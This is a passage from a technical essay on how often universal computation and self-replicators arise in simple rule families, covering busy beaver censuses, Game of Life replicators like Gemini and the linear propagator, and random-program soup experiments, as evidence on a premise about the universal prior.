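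The screen misses rules whose possibilities don't show up from random starts. Cohen reports some that support a glider but rarely or never produce one that way. Life itself can do far more than random starts show. Eppstein describes a pattern by Brice Due in which each block of about four million Life cells acts as one cell of another automaton. With enough blocks, Life can run any other rule of its type, taking 35,328 ticks for each tick of the imitated rule. *Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution in Immigration Games* (2020) reports proofs that thirty Life-like rules are universal and describes many more as likely to be.

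Counting the complex rules would be much easier if a formula could identify them from their tables. The computer scientist Christopher Langton proposed using the fraction of table entries that give a live cell, which for Life is 140 out of 512. He and others conjectured that complex behaviour is concentrated at intermediate values, between order and chaos. But Cohen points out that rules with the same fraction can behave quite differently, and a 1993 search by other researchers found no sharp critical value. For now, people have to examine rules one by one.

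### Small Turing machines

The most complete census covers Turing machines with five states and two symbols. For each of the ten combinations of state and symbol, a machine's table either holds one of 20 instructions or is blank, which makes the machine halt. That gives 21^10, or 16,679,880,978,201, machines, so about 44 bits can specify any one of them. The fifth busy beaver number is the largest number of steps that any of these machines takes before halting when it starts on a tape of 0s.

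In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state Turing machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. An online collaboration later proved that no five-state machine runs longer and still halts. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) explains the proof, which a computer has checked. The proof had to settle whether each five-state machine halts, so it also shows how many do.

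The enumeration starts with an empty table and fills in an entry only when the machine first reaches it. It counts machines as one if they differ only in the names of their states or in which way they first move. This leaves 181,385,789 machines, of which 48,379,894 halt and 133,005,895 run forever. A simple test showed that 126,994,099 of those that run forever are in a loop, either returning to exactly the same configuration or repeating it further along the tape.

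The other 6,011,796, about one in 30 of all the machines, needed other methods. Some bounce back and forth between the ends of a growing pattern, some draw fractals, and some count in base 2, base 3 or even base 3/2. Thirteen needed individual proofs. One of these, Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for more than 5 × 10^51 steps and then enters a loop 8,468,569,863 steps long. This behavior arose without design, but nobody has found anything like a living world in these machines. Whether a five-state machine can be universal is still an open question.

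One in 30 is not a share of the universal prior. A machine that heads right forever on its first instruction never uses its other nine table entries, so it stands for almost 800 billion complete tables. Machines that do something elaborate use more entries and stand for far fewer tables, so they probably make up less than one in 30 of the complete tables. But the enumeration also leaves out machines that use all ten entries, because with no entry left blank they obviously never halt. Blanchard and colleagues already know of some with much bigger loops than that of Skelet #1.

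Adding a sixth state gives about 33 billion machines after the same reduction, and 1,214 of them remain unsettled. One of these, Antihydra, runs forever only if a certain sequence of whole numbers never has more than twice as many odd terms as even ones. The sequence resembles the one in the Collatz problem, which has been unsolved for decades. A table of about 56 bits can therefore produce a hard mathematical problem, although a machine can be hard to predict without computing anything like a world.

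The table below shows how many extra bits it takes to get from an arbitrary member of each family to one with the property. For universality, these numbers are upper limits, because more members may turn out to be universal.

| Family | Members | Property | Number with it | Extra bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows of cells | 256 | Proof of universality | 4 | 6 |
| Life-like rules | 262,144 | Glider from a 3 by 3 box | 424 | 9.3 |
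| Life-like rules | 262,144 | Proof of universality | 30 | 13.1 |
| Five-state Turing machines | 181,385,789 | Endless, but not caught by the loop test | 6,011,796 | 4.9 |

All four figures are small compared with Xu's budget of 128 bits. If rich worlds are as common among slightly longer programs as these properties are here, the first step of the premise takes very few bits.

### What the machines print

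Another line of work runs small machines and counts how often each output appears. It began with the 4,096 two-state, two-symbol machines, which *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) compares with cellular automata. *On the Kolmogorov-Chaitin Complexity for short sequences* (2007) reports that the most frequent outputs stayed much the same when the run length, inputs and sample size changed.

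Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012) extended this to five states in *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines*. Their convention for halting gives 22^10 machines, about 2.66 × 10^13. They used symmetries to avoid running them all, stopped each run at 500 steps, and counted how often the halting machines left each string on the tape. Strings that many machines print have short descriptions, so the counts can be used to estimate description length for every string of up to 11 bits and most strings of 12 to 16 bits.

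This is a small-scale version of the universal prior, but it doesn't show how many programs contain rich worlds. The count includes only machines that halt within 500 steps. A program with evolving life in it would run for vastly longer and might never halt, so the method would discard it.

### The smallest universal systems

Rule 110 takes eight bits to specify, but Cook's proof that it is universal also needs a special starting row. The data sit in the middle of the row, a pattern that encodes the program repeats forever to the right, and another pattern that acts as a clock repeats forever to the left. The proof does not apply to a row that is blank outside the data. A computer program can generate the repeating patterns because each has a finite description, but generating them takes more bits than specifying the rule.

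With such preparations, the person who sets up the row might be doing the computing instead of the rule. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025), in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, checked this for Rule 110. Cook's proof goes through a chain of simpler machines. The last one removes symbols from the front of a string and adds others to its end according to a fixed list. Cotler and colleagues calculated how much computation it takes to translate a problem along the whole chain and read off the answer. This amount grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so the translation is too simple to be doing the computing itself.

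The smallest claimed universal Turing machine has two states and three symbols. There are 12^6 = 2,985,984 machines of that size, so specifying one of them takes about 21.5 bits. Wolfram suspected that this machine was universal and offered a prize for a proof. Alex Smith, then an undergraduate, won it in 2007. Smith's proof needs an infinite starting tape that never repeats, and a simpler, non-universal process writes this tape. Critics, including the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt, objected that two systems can be universal together when neither is universal alone, so the universality may come partly from the process that writes the tape.

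The prior depends on the full length of the program, so it doesn't matter which part makes the system universal. A program that runs Smith's machine in this way has to include the process that writes the tape, so its length is the sum of both. The 8 bits for Rule 110 and the 21.5 bits for Smith's machine are therefore underestimates of the program length needed for a universal world.

### Programs that never halt

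Calude and Stay's *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* gives a general result that seems to make rich programs rare. If an N-bit program halts after exactly t steps, a program a few bits longer can run it, count the steps and print t. So t has a description of little more than N bits, but most large numbers have no description that short. A 100-bit program can therefore halt at only a tiny proportion of the step counts that take, say, 300 binary digits to write.

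Calude and Stay make this precise with a threshold of 2^(2N + 2d + 1) steps, where d is the number of bits the step counter adds. For N = 100 and d = 2, the threshold is 2^205, or about 5 × 10^61 steps. Beyond it, the times at which the program can still halt become ever sparser. The program will almost certainly not halt at a later time picked at random from a distribution that a computer can calculate.

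The randomness here is partly in the choice of time, so the theorem doesn't give the number of programs that halt late. The five-state census does give a count, and only 183 of the 48,379,894 halting machines needed a long simulation to show that they halt. The exceptions can be extreme, though. The best six-state machine known halts after so many steps that ordinary notation can't express the number.

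The theorem has no consequences for the programs that matter to Christiano's premise. It puts a program that prints 0 forever in the same group as one that runs the Game of Life forever on an enormous grid, because neither halts. Most programs that compute a world would also be in that group, and such a world could be full of life for 10^100 years.

### Why the share does not shrink with length

The share of programs that run a rich system doesn't fall below a fixed minimum as programs get longer. Suppose that some string of c bits makes the universal machine interpret everything after it as input to a rich system. A random tape starts with this string with probability 2^-c, and the machine then runs the rich system whatever bits follow. At least 2^-c of the prior's random tapes therefore run a rich system, and the share may be higher because other strings can start an interpreter too.

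This argument does not depend on program length. The proportion of strings that begin with the interpreter is 2^-c whether the strings are 1,000 bits long or a million.

With c = 50, the share is at least about one tape in 10^15. With c = 200, it is at least about one in 10^60. The bound is always above zero, but the 150 extra bits lower it by a factor of about 10^45. Xu's figure of 4 to 6 bytes for the Game of Life would put c near 50 in a terse language. The 96-byte program on his list would put it above 750.

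The bound covers the rich system as a whole, not life within it. If only a fraction of the system's random starting states produce life, the bound for living worlds shrinks by that fraction. If life needs a particular seed that takes k bits to describe, the bound is 2^-(c + k). If the system is universal, the interpreter can translate the random bits into starting states that make the system run arbitrary programs. Each k-bit program for that system then has a weight of at least 2^-(c + k), so the first universal prior contains something like a second one, scaled down by a factor of 2^c.

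The answer depends on c, which depends on the machine. *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness*, by Calude and two colleagues, determines whether each program of up to 84 bits halts on one simple register machine. Those that halt do so within 100 instructions, whereas a Turing machine with a 44-bit table can run for 47 million steps before halting. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a universal machine also needs an interpreter to use the table, but it shows how little short programs can do in a simple programming language.

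*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs, for any chosen m, a universal machine with no programs shorter than m bits. The machine reads a string of m bits, uses it to scramble the actions of an agent that interacts with the program, and then runs the rest of the tape normally. This makes every program m bits longer. But if a program ignores the agent's actions, all 2^m strings give the same result, and their combined weight equals the weight of the original program. The length of the shortest program can therefore be very misleading, which is a reason to compare total weights instead.

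### Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence

Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence, set out in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), is a much stronger claim than the 2^-c bound. It states that almost all processes that are not obviously simple are equally sophisticated as computations, so nearly any rule with complicated behaviour should be universal. If he is right, the one-in-18 figure for the elementary rules is roughly the share that are universal, and specifying a universal program takes only a few bits in almost any family of programs.

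The best evidence for the principle is its successful predictions. Wolfram conjectured from the look of its patterns that Rule 110 was universal, and Cook then proved it. Wolfram was also right that the two-state, three-symbol Turing machine is universal, if one accepts the starting tape used in Smith's proof. But Wolfram picked out both cases as promising, and proofs of universality exist for only thirty of the 262,144 Life-like rules.

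The principle is hard to test because "obviously simple" has no definition. If a complicated-looking rule turned out not to be universal, a defender could say that it had been obviously simple all along. Complicated-looking behaviour is also weak evidence of universality. Started from a blank tape, Skelet #1 looks complicated for its first 10^50 steps but ends in a loop. This doesn't refute the principle, because the machine might behave differently from other starting tapes.

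In the 1950s, Richard Friedberg and Albert Muchnik independently proved that some problems are unsolvable by any computer and yet strictly easier than the halting problem. Systems of intermediate power therefore exist, which rules out the strongest reading of the principle. It can only mean that such systems rarely appear unless somebody constructs them on purpose. This may well be true, since the known examples are highly artificial, but nobody has proved it.

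Even if the principle holds, it supports the premise less than it seems to. A universal system may need a long and delicate starting state to carry out a given computation. Universality doesn't guarantee replicators either. Cotler and colleagues built a universal cellular automaton in which non-trivial self-replication is impossible.

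## Replicators built in the Game of Life and other cellular automata

A world that can run any computation may still have no replicators, so researchers have to show that they are possible under each set of laws, usually by building one. John von Neumann designed the first replicator in the 1940s, and the first working one in the Game of Life dates from 2013 or 2018, depending on what counts as a replicator.

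### Von Neumann's design

The mathematician von Neumann wanted to know whether a machine could copy itself. As Sipper explains in *Artificial Self-Replication*, he was interested in the logic of the process and had no plans to build such a machine out of chemicals. His early models, whose parts moved through continuous space, proved hard to work with. His friend Stanislaw Ulam suggested a grid of cells, and von Neumann devised a rule with 29 states per cell.

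A machine that builds things from a description runs into trouble when it has to build itself. If the description is part of the machine, it must include a description of the description, and so on without end. Von Neumann put the description on a tape beside the machine and used it twice:

1. A constructor reads the tape as instructions and builds the machine they describe. The instructions cover the machine but not the tape.
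2. A copier reads the same tape again, this time as a plain string of symbols, and writes out a duplicate.
3. The duplicate goes to the new machine, which now has everything the old one had.

Living cells use DNA in the same two ways, reading genes to make proteins and copying the whole molecule before they divide. Von Neumann worked out this scheme before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

Reading the tape twice also makes inheritance possible. If an error changes one symbol on the tape, the constructor builds a slightly different machine and the copier duplicates the changed tape. If that machine still works, its descendants inherit the change, as evolution requires.

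Von Neumann's constructor extends an arm over empty cells and sets them one at a time. It is universal, meaning that for any finite pattern of inactive cells there is a tape that makes it build that pattern. It can build itself because it is one of those patterns, and it can add extras such as a computer. Von Neumann died before he finished the work, and Arthur Burks published the design in 1966. Cotler and colleagues give an estimate of 50,000 to 200,000 cells for the whole machine. *Self-Replicating Strands that Self-Assemble into User-Specified Meshes* (Ewaschuk and Turney, 2005) reported that programmers had got such a machine running, although a computer of the time would have needed many weeks to make one copy. Adam Goucher and William Buckley have since reduced a universal constructor to 12,877 cells including its tape, the smallest known according to *Zero-Cell/Zero-Residue* (2025).

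### Smaller machines and longer rules

In 1968 Edgar Codd reduced the number of states from 29 to 8. *Fully self-directed replication* (2018), a post by Goucher, traces this to a bet in a pub. Tim Hutton first built Codd's machine in 2010, with slight corrections. It would take an estimated 1,000 years to copy itself.

Christopher Langton got a much smaller replicator by giving up universality. His loop has 86 cells in an automaton with 8 states. A sheath encloses a circulating string of instructions, which the loop carries out four times, once for each side of the daughter loop. The loop then copies the string into the daughter. Replication takes 151 ticks. The loop makes more daughters on its other sides until it runs out of room and freezes. A colony therefore has fertile loops around its edge and a dead core, so the number of fertile loops grows only in proportion to time.

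John Byl reduced the loop to 12 cells and 6 states, and his version copies itself every 25 ticks. Under Edward Fredkin's two-state rule, in which a cell becomes live when an odd number of its neighbours are live, even a single live cell replicates. But so does every other pattern, including a digitised photograph of Fredkin, so the copying is due to the rule rather than the pattern. Cotler and colleagues compare this to red dye spreading through water.

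The smaller replicators depend on longer rules. Goucher measures a rule's length by the number of bits needed to pick it out from all rules of its type. Life's rule takes 18 bits. In Codd's and Langton's automata, a cell's next state depends on its own state and those of four neighbours, which gives 8,352 arrangements, ignoring rotations. Specifying the next state takes three bits for each arrangement, or 25,056 bits in total. A 32-state version of von Neumann's automaton takes 167,772,160 bits.

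These figures count every entry in the rule's table. A program could generate the table from far fewer bits if the entries follow regularities, as they largely do in designed rules. Still, Langton's table written out in full would take 3,132 bytes, three times the upper end of Xu's range for an entire living world.

The universal prior gives more weight to a simple rule with a huge replicator than to a complicated rule with a tiny one, because every program has to specify its rule, but a large enough random soup will contain the replicator by chance.

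### Building at a distance with gliders

Conway argued early on that universal constructors are possible in the Game of Life. Esolang, a wiki on unusual programming languages, credits the result to *Winning Ways*, the 1982 book by Elwyn Berlekamp, Conway and Richard Guy. But no one published a full design. In *New Technology from the Replicator Project* (2013), Dave Greene, a Life enthusiast who later built the first candidate replicator, guessed that simulating one replication of a machine built along those lines would take a planet-sized computer a geological epoch.

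The argument relies on collisions between gliders, whose results depend on the gliders' exact positions and timing. The gliders may vanish, leave a block behind or turn into something else. Three suitably placed gliders can produce one of the larger spaceships. A machine that can send gliders to the right places at the right times can therefore build many patterns from a distance. But collisions can't produce every pattern, so builders restrict their claims to patterns that gliders can construct.

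The hard part is aiming. *Building arbitrary Life patterns in 15 gliders* explains how a single line of gliders can do it:

1. The gliders run along one track towards a block, which acts as an elbow. Depending on the gaps between gliders, they push the elbow away, pull it closer, or make it emit a new glider at right angles.
2. The position of the elbow determines the track of the new glider. By moving the elbow between shots, the stream can send gliders along many different tracks.
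3. These gliders reach the building site one at a time. Each changes a small target there and leaves it still before the next arrives, so their timing need not be exact.
4. They can assemble a group of still objects that releases many gliders at once when a final glider hits it. This supplies the precisely timed collisions that harder constructions need.

A line of gliders can build anything that gliders arriving from all directions could build, but it needs many more gliders. The gaps between gliders encode all the instructions.

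Chapman (2004) announced a working construction arm that he and Greene had built, in *A Prototype Programmable Universal Constructor for Conway's Life*. The arm read its program at one bit every 850 ticks from a row of small still patterns, with boats for 1s and blocks for 0s. The example program turned a block into an eater, a still pattern that can absorb gliders. In 2009 Goucher combined the arm with a computer, but the result was so large and slow that nobody programmed it to copy itself.

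### Gemini

Andrew Wade, a programmer, announced Gemini in May 2010. Earlier constructors had stored coded instructions and used elaborate machinery to turn them into gliders. Wade removed most of this decoding machinery. For each glider the construction arm needed, the tape had a glider on the corresponding track at the corresponding time.

Gemini has two identical halves, with a tape of gliders running back and forth between them. LifeWiki's *Gemini* gives its size as 846,278 live cells, in a box about 4.2 million cells on each side. Almost all of those cells are in the tape's gliders, since a construction unit has only about 16,000, according to *Geminoid Research* (2010). The arms in each half build a new unit and demolish an old one. After 33,699,586 ticks, the whole pattern reappears 5,120 cells away vertically and 1,024 horizontally. It was the first spaceship in Life to travel in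 a direction that wasn't horizontal, vertical or exactly diagonal.

The press called Gemini a replicator, as in Physics Today's *Gamer creates self-replicating mathematical organism* (2010). Greene disagreed, because the number of copies of a replicator has to increase over time, and there is never more than one Gemini. Like a glider, Gemini rebuilds itself a little further along and leaves nothing behind, though a glider does this much faster. In von Neumann's terms, Gemini has a constructor that reads its tape repeatedly, but no copier to duplicate the tape.

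### The linear propagator

Greene added the copier in his linear propagator, which he published in three versions on 23 November 2013. According to LifeWiki's *Linear propagator*, the first has 290,096 live cells in a box about 14.8 million cells on each side. After 237,228,340 ticks it returns to its original state, with a second copy 256 cells to the north that is 277 ticks behind. The third version takes 88,965,198 ticks and fits in a box about 3.7 million cells on each side. Its gliders go round their loop three times per copy, twice to build the new machine and once to copy the tape, as in von Neumann's scheme.

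Each propagator can produce only one child, which then blocks the way. The line grows by one machine per cycle, and only the newest can reproduce. LifeWiki calls the propagator "arguably" the first replicator in Life, since some people think a replicator should be able to have several offspring. Greene also considered the one-child limit unsatisfactory and proposed a diamond-shaped machine that could spread in all directions.

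The propagator can be used to estimate roughly how many bits it takes to specify a designed replicator exactly. Almost all of its 290,096 live cells belong to five-cell gliders, so it has about 58,000 gliders, half of which carry the construction information. At ten bits for each gap between those gliders, the seed takes roughly 300,000 bits. Nobody has tried to compress it, so the true minimum may be much lower. But Xu allowed 64 bits for a seed that leads to intelligence, and no known replicator in Life has a description nearly that short.

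### A replicator that imitates any rule

Goucher announced the 0E0P metacell on 12 November 2018. Like the blocks in Brice Due's pattern, a metacell acts as one cell of another automaton. In earlier metacells for Life, a dead cell was still an enormous machine, only switched off, so even an empty region of the simulated grid had to be full of machinery. In Goucher's, a dead cell is empty space, which is why the name is short for "0 encoded by 0 population".

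A live cell therefore has to build its neighbours from nothing. The metacell receives a number from 1 to 7 from each neighbouring metacell and counts an empty neighbouring site as 0. It uses these four numbers to look up its new state in a stored table of 8^4 = 4,096 entries. If the new state is 0, the metacell destroys itself. Otherwise it builds a copy of itself in each vacant neighbouring site, sends its new state to its neighbours and then destroys itself, which frees the site for the next generation. Goucher's video shows one metacell making four copies. At one point there are thirteen metacells, and by the end only one remains. Each pixel of the video covers a million cells, and each frame took an hour to compute.

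With other tables, the population grows without limit. Goucher describes the metacell as the first replicator in Life with unbounded fecundity, meaning that the number of machines able to reproduce has no upper limit. Any finite pattern from any two-state rule with Life's neighbourhood can also run inside Life as a finite group of metacells, at a much larger scale. The table also makes the metacell more like an organism than the propagator is, because the machine passes its offspring data that determine what they do next. Nobody has tested whether such data could vary and be selected.

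### Any constructible pattern from 15 gliders

Goucher and Greene then worked on a way to build any constructible pattern from a fixed number of gliders. Each target needs different instructions, and the arrangement of a fixed number of gliders can hold unlimited information only if some of the gaps between them can be as wide as necessary. Their method therefore encodes the instructions in a distance.

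A moving object approaches a fixed machine from very far away, and a signal glider shuttles between them. Each round trip halves the remaining distance. On each trip the machine detects whether the distance was odd or even and feeds the resulting binary digit to a construction arm. The builders call this design a reverse caber-tosser, after an older pattern in which the distance doubles with each trip. The object finally crashes into the machine, and whatever the arm has built by then has to clear away the wreckage and the long trails of debris.

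The first version, in 2018, used 329 gliders, but nobody worked out the clean-up. In November 2022 a group of enthusiasts led by Pavel Grankovskiy finished a complete design with 16 gliders, and soon reduced the number to 15. To build a pattern called the Decimal Counter, the design uses 1,665,791 bits of instructions. Only 58,173 of these are for the counter itself, and most of the rest build a better construction arm. The starting gap, measured in cells, is a number with more than 500,000 digits. This is far too large for any simulator, so the demonstration reads 28 bits from the gap and receives the others from a stream of spaceships.

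Given enough empty space, 15 gliders, the simplest moving pattern in Life, can produce a replicator or anything else gliders can make. This doesn't shorten the description, because a program that sets up the 15 gliders has to state the distance, which takes as many bits to write out as the instructions.

### HighLife's small replicator

HighLife differs from Life in one of the 18 entries in its rule table, and it has a 12-cell replicator that nobody had to engineer. Every 12 ticks, the replicator produces two copies of itself along a diagonal line. Copies that arrive at the same place cancel out, so a place on the line holds a replicator after a cycle only if exactly one of the two neighboring places held one before. Starting from one replicator, there are 2, 2, 4, 2, 4, 4, 8 and 2 after the first eight cycles. The number of replicators can exceed any limit, but it keeps falling back to two.

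Greene says this is by far the most common kind of replicator that people find in rules like Life. *Replicators* describes another whose population rises and falls in the same way, in a rule where a cell is born if it has three or six live neighbours and survives if it has two, four or five. No small replicator like these is known in Life itself.

HighLife's replicator has no tape and no constructor. Its shape happens to develop into two copies of itself, so no instructions are inherited and evolution has only the shape to work on. Langton's loop gives evolution only slightly more to work on. Goucher notes that one can lengthen its sides by adding "move forward" instructions, whereas Byl's loop works with only one set of instructions. Ewaschuk and Turney say that a loop with altered cells will probably either stop replicating or repair itself. The Life machines are large partly because they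 have a tape that can describe other things.

### Computing without replicating

Cotler and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "universal" and show that a world able to run a universal computer need not allow self-replication. Many people had expected that it would, since every general programming language allows quines, programs that print their own code.

An automaton is locally universal if a universal Turing machine can run in a limited region of the grid, which may grow as the computation needs more memory. It is globally universal if it can imitate every automaton of the same or lower dimension by representing each imitated cell with a block of its own cells, with neighbouring cells represented by neighbouring blocks. Both definitions require a simple translation, like the one for Rule 110.

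They also need a minimum standard for replication, since no one has a full definition. An automaton meets their condition if some bounded pattern with at least two distinct stages can multiply without limit. This excludes dye and single cells that spread without changing, but not much else. A gun, a Life pattern that fires gliders forever, would pass because its gliders multiply and change shape as they move, so passing proves little. Failing is strong evidence against replication because the test is so weak.

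Their "non-talking heads" automaton fails it. It has a row of cells, each of which holds a tape symbol and may also hold an arrow and a Turing machine's head. With one head, the automaton runs a universal Turing machine. With several, two extra rules apply. First, heads that come next to each other halt permanently. Second, each head leaves an arrow in every cell it moves out of, showing which way it went, and a head halts if it is about to enter a cell whose arrow points the way it is travelling. The arrows on a head's own trail always point towards it, so this rule only stops it from entering another head's territory.

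A head can therefore never get past the starting place of the next head on either side. But any pattern that changes must contain a head, so it could multiply only by creating new heads or recruiting existing ones, and both are impossible here. Although the automaton can copy any stretch of tape, as a quine does, it can't copy a head.

Global universality, by contrast, does imply replication, because a globally universal automaton can imitate von Neumann's in blocks. Cotler and colleagues say any future definition of replication should preserve this implication, which is reasonable, since otherwise a perfect imitation of a replicator wouldn't count as one. They also show that replication doesn't require global universality, using reversible automata, in which no two states of the grid lead to the same next state. Some reversible automata contain von Neumann's replicator, because any automaton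 can run inside a reversible one with an extra dimension. But no reversible automaton can imitate the rule that turns every cell blank. Starting from a repeating pattern, a reversible automaton can reach only finitely many states, and since no two of them lead to the same next state, it must eventually return to that pattern instead of staying blank.

The three classes therefore form a strict hierarchy. All globally universal automata allow universal self-replicators, but some automata that allow them aren't globally universal. All automata that allow universal self-replicators are locally universal, but some locally universal ones don't allow replicators at all.

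Replicators can also work on a very thin grid. Cotler and colleagues modified von Neumann's machine to build its copy at its own height, inside a strip 2,000 cells high. Treating each column of the strip as one cell gives a one-dimensional replicator. Each cell of this automaton has 29^2000 possible states, so its rule table is too large to write out, but a program can generate it from von Neumann's rule with a few extra lines.

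### Where Life and Rule 110 stand

Bruno Durand and Zsuzsanna Róka showed that the Game of Life is globally universal, so we would know that replicators are possible in it even if no one had built one. The ones people have built also show that replicators can be small enough to simulate.

It is not known whether Rule 110 allows universal self-replicators. Cook proved that the rule is locally universal, but a locally universal rule may have no replicators. A proof that Rule 110 is globally universal would settle the question, but the existing construction doesn't lead to one. Cotler and colleagues conjecture that Rule 110 does allow universal self-replicators and think an extension of that construction might prove it. Rule 110, whose table has eight bits, would then be by far the simplest rule known to allow them.

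No one knows whether most rules allow replicators, either. Cotler and colleagues think it plausible that the share of locally universal automata shrinks towards zero as rules get more states or a wider neighbourhood. They hope that simpler kinds of replication, which don't need universality, are more widespread. If so, the second step of the premise would add very few bits in most families of rules. For now the number of added bits is known only for particular rules, and Life needs none beyond those that specify the rule itself.

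### Empty space and exact copies

The builders of these machines placed them in empty grids. A soup can supply empty space, as it did for the 8 by 8 pattern, but a replicator needs far more of it. The third version of the linear propagator needs an empty margin of about 89 million cells on every side to stay safe for one cycle. Including this margin, the patch is about 182 million cells on each side, and about one random patch of that size in 10^(10^16) will match it.

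But the next copy needs another 89 million ticks, and by then debris from outside may have crossed the margin. A single stray glider could ruin the tape by destroying one of its gliders, because every gap between them matters. Larger margins only postpone this, so a growing population must eventually cope with ground that isn't empty. In 2021 Wade made a prototype that clears away the still debris a soup leaves behind. LifeWiki's *Andrew J. Wade* presents it as a plausible mechanism for a Life replicator. The reverse caber-tosser also cleans up after itself, but it can clear only debris whose positions its designers knew in advance.

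Cotler and colleagues leave noise and debris as open problems. They want the organism to correct its own errors, because running the entire grid on an error-correcting simulation would also protect it but would show nothing about the organism. Von Neumann saw replication as a step towards a world in which machines compete to get their own descriptions onto the constructor's tape. Cotler and colleagues also ask what an automaton needs before that kind of competition can start.

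In all these cases, someone also supplied the first replicator. Chou and Reggia noted in *Emergence of self-replicating structures in a cellular automata space* (1997) that every earlier model had started with a complete copy of its replicator and used a rule that worked only for that structure. Life's rule wasn't made to suit any replicator, but enthusiasts took more than forty years to build the machines in it.

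## Do replicators arise unaided?

Random computer code can produce a replicator within minutes, far faster than enthusiasts could build one in the Game of Life. The difference seems to come mostly from how long the shortest replicator is and whether anything protects it from its surroundings, both of which take bits to specify.

### A soup of random programs

*Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that starts with 131,072 (2^17) programs of 64 random bytes each. The programs run in a modified version of Brainfuck, a language with only eight commands. The modified version has ten commands and no input or output. Two of the commands copy a byte from one place on the tape to another, and because the tape also holds the program, a program can rewrite itself while it runs. The other 246 possible byte values do nothing when the machine reaches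 them, so they can serve as data.

In each round, or epoch, the simulation pairs programs at random. It joins each pair into one 128-byte tape, runs the tape from its first byte for at most 8,192 steps, then cuts it in half and returns both halves to the population. The simulation has no fitness function and no built-in rule for copying programs.

A replicator in this soup is a program that copies itself over its partner. One that appeared in the runs is a short loop. Each pass moves the write head one place left, copies one byte there and moves the read head one place right. Both heads start at the first byte, so the write head's first step left wraps it around to the far end of the partner's half. The copy comes out backwards, but it still works because the program reads the same in both directions.

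The researchers detected takeovers with a measure they call high-order entropy, which is roughly the variety of the soup's bytes minus the space they take up after compression. It is close to zero for random bytes, which are varied but don't compress, and high for a soup full of copies, which has varied bytes and compresses well. They also labeled every byte with its origin, and copying a byte copied its label. Without replicators, the number of distinct labels falls gradually from about eight million to about three million and stays there. When a replicator takes over, the number collapses.

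Such a takeover occurred within 16,000 epochs in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. In one run that the team traced byte by byte, the first replicator formed around epoch 2,355 from bytes that programs had copied from tape to tape. It could not handle zeros, which then spread through the soup, and a different family of replicators eventually took over.

The team concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and each other. The random starting bytes seemed to contain a replicator too rarely to explain the takeovers. Only 3 runs in 1,000 had a takeover within the first 128 epochs, compared with 22 per cent when the team planted one hand-written replicator. Mutation seemed unnecessary, since about half the runs had a takeover within 16,000 epochs with no mutation and a fixed sequence of pairings.

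### Other languages

Forth is a family of languages that keep their working values on a stack. In the version tested on paired programs, a single byte can replicate by copying itself onto the first byte of the partner program. Replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs, and ones that copied the whole tape soon developed from the one-byte kind.

The team also tried the machine code of the Z80, a real 8-bit processor not designed for such experiments. On a grid of 16-byte programs, replicators appeared that pushed bytes onto the stack, which happened to lie in the partner's half of the tape. Several variants often coexisted at first, but replicators that used the Z80's block-copy instructions usually displaced them. Cotler and colleagues mention an earlier result, in which John Koza found replicators among Lisp programs by random search.

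The exception was SUBLEQ, a language with one instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps if the result is not positive. The shortest replicator the team managed to write takes 60 bytes, probably because SUBLEQ has no copy command and must build copying out of subtractions. They then devised a variant in which 25 bytes are enough. When they planted either replicator in a soup, its copies often took over quickly. But soups that started with only random bytes were still almost uniformly random after billions of executions.

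A particular sequence of 25 bytes has a probability of 2^-200, or about 1 in 10^60, of appearing at a given place. Other sequences may work as well, which improves the odds, but no laboratory could run enough programs to expect one by chance. The universal prior has no such limit, because a program that sets up 10^70 tapes is only a few symbols longer than one that sets up a hundred thousand. The larger soup would almost certainly contain the 25-byte replicator from the start, and about 10^145 tapes would be enough for the 60-byte one. SUBLEQ is therefore much weaker evidence against the premise than it looks, provided a huge soup protects its programs as well as the small ones did.

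### How common replicators are in random code

The 2024 team could detect a replicator only once its copies had spread, so they couldn't measure the appearance of replicators separately from their takeover. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), two of whom were on the 2024 team, built a detector for individual replicators. It runs a program next to random bytes, then runs the resulting copy next to fresh random bytes, and so on for five generations. It runs this test nine times and counts the program as a replicator if at least 48 of its 64 bytes are copied reliably.

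They then compared the soup with simpler ways of producing programs. The soup's figure counts two programs for each interaction, because an interaction can change both.

| Source of the programs | Programs tested per replicator | In bits |
|---|---|---|
| Paired interactions, as in the soup | 5,000,000 | 22.3 |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 | 24.8 |
| Random bytes, in the proportions the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1,700,000 | 20.7 |
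| Random bytes, half of them commands | 450,000 | 18.8 |
| The same, with the byte 64 counted among the commands | 94,000 | 16.5 |

The byte 64 helps because it makes it easier to place the two heads exactly one program length apart.

So the soup is only about six times faster than drawing whole programs at random, and random draws are faster once they contain more commands. The result is similar at a lower mutation rate, though the choice of bytes matters more. When each byte had a 1 in 200 chance of changing per step, the soup needed almost a billion programs with uniformly random replacement bytes, but only 1.9 million with the best mixture in the table.

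Knierim and colleagues also tested whether replicators have to build up from smaller copied pieces. They cancelled interactions that joined pieces beyond a chosen level of complexity. Replicators still appeared, a little more slowly under the tightest limits, but they no longer took over the soup. This is to be expected, since a replicator spreads by copying itself. Even when the limits ruled out all copying, a replicator appeared in 40 per cent of runs lasting 50 million epochs, because programs could still raise or lower the value of a byte.

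These results weaken the 2024 team's explanation of its findings. Self-modification isn't an especially good way of discovering replicators, although a replicator can spread only where programs can write on one another. This mostly supports the premise, because replicators are common in this kind of code and don't need special dynamics to produce them. With all byte values equally likely, a soup of 2^30 tapes would start with about 37 replicators.

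The frequencies depend on the language, though. Knierim and colleagues mainly used a dialect in which the read head moves by itself after each copy, and a minimal copying program needs only four bytes. A soup of the 2024 size would go through five million programs in about 38 epochs, yet most of the 2024 runs had no takeover in 16,000 epochs. The easier dialect probably explains part of that gap, and the deaths of early replicators probably explain the rest.

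### What the soups take for granted

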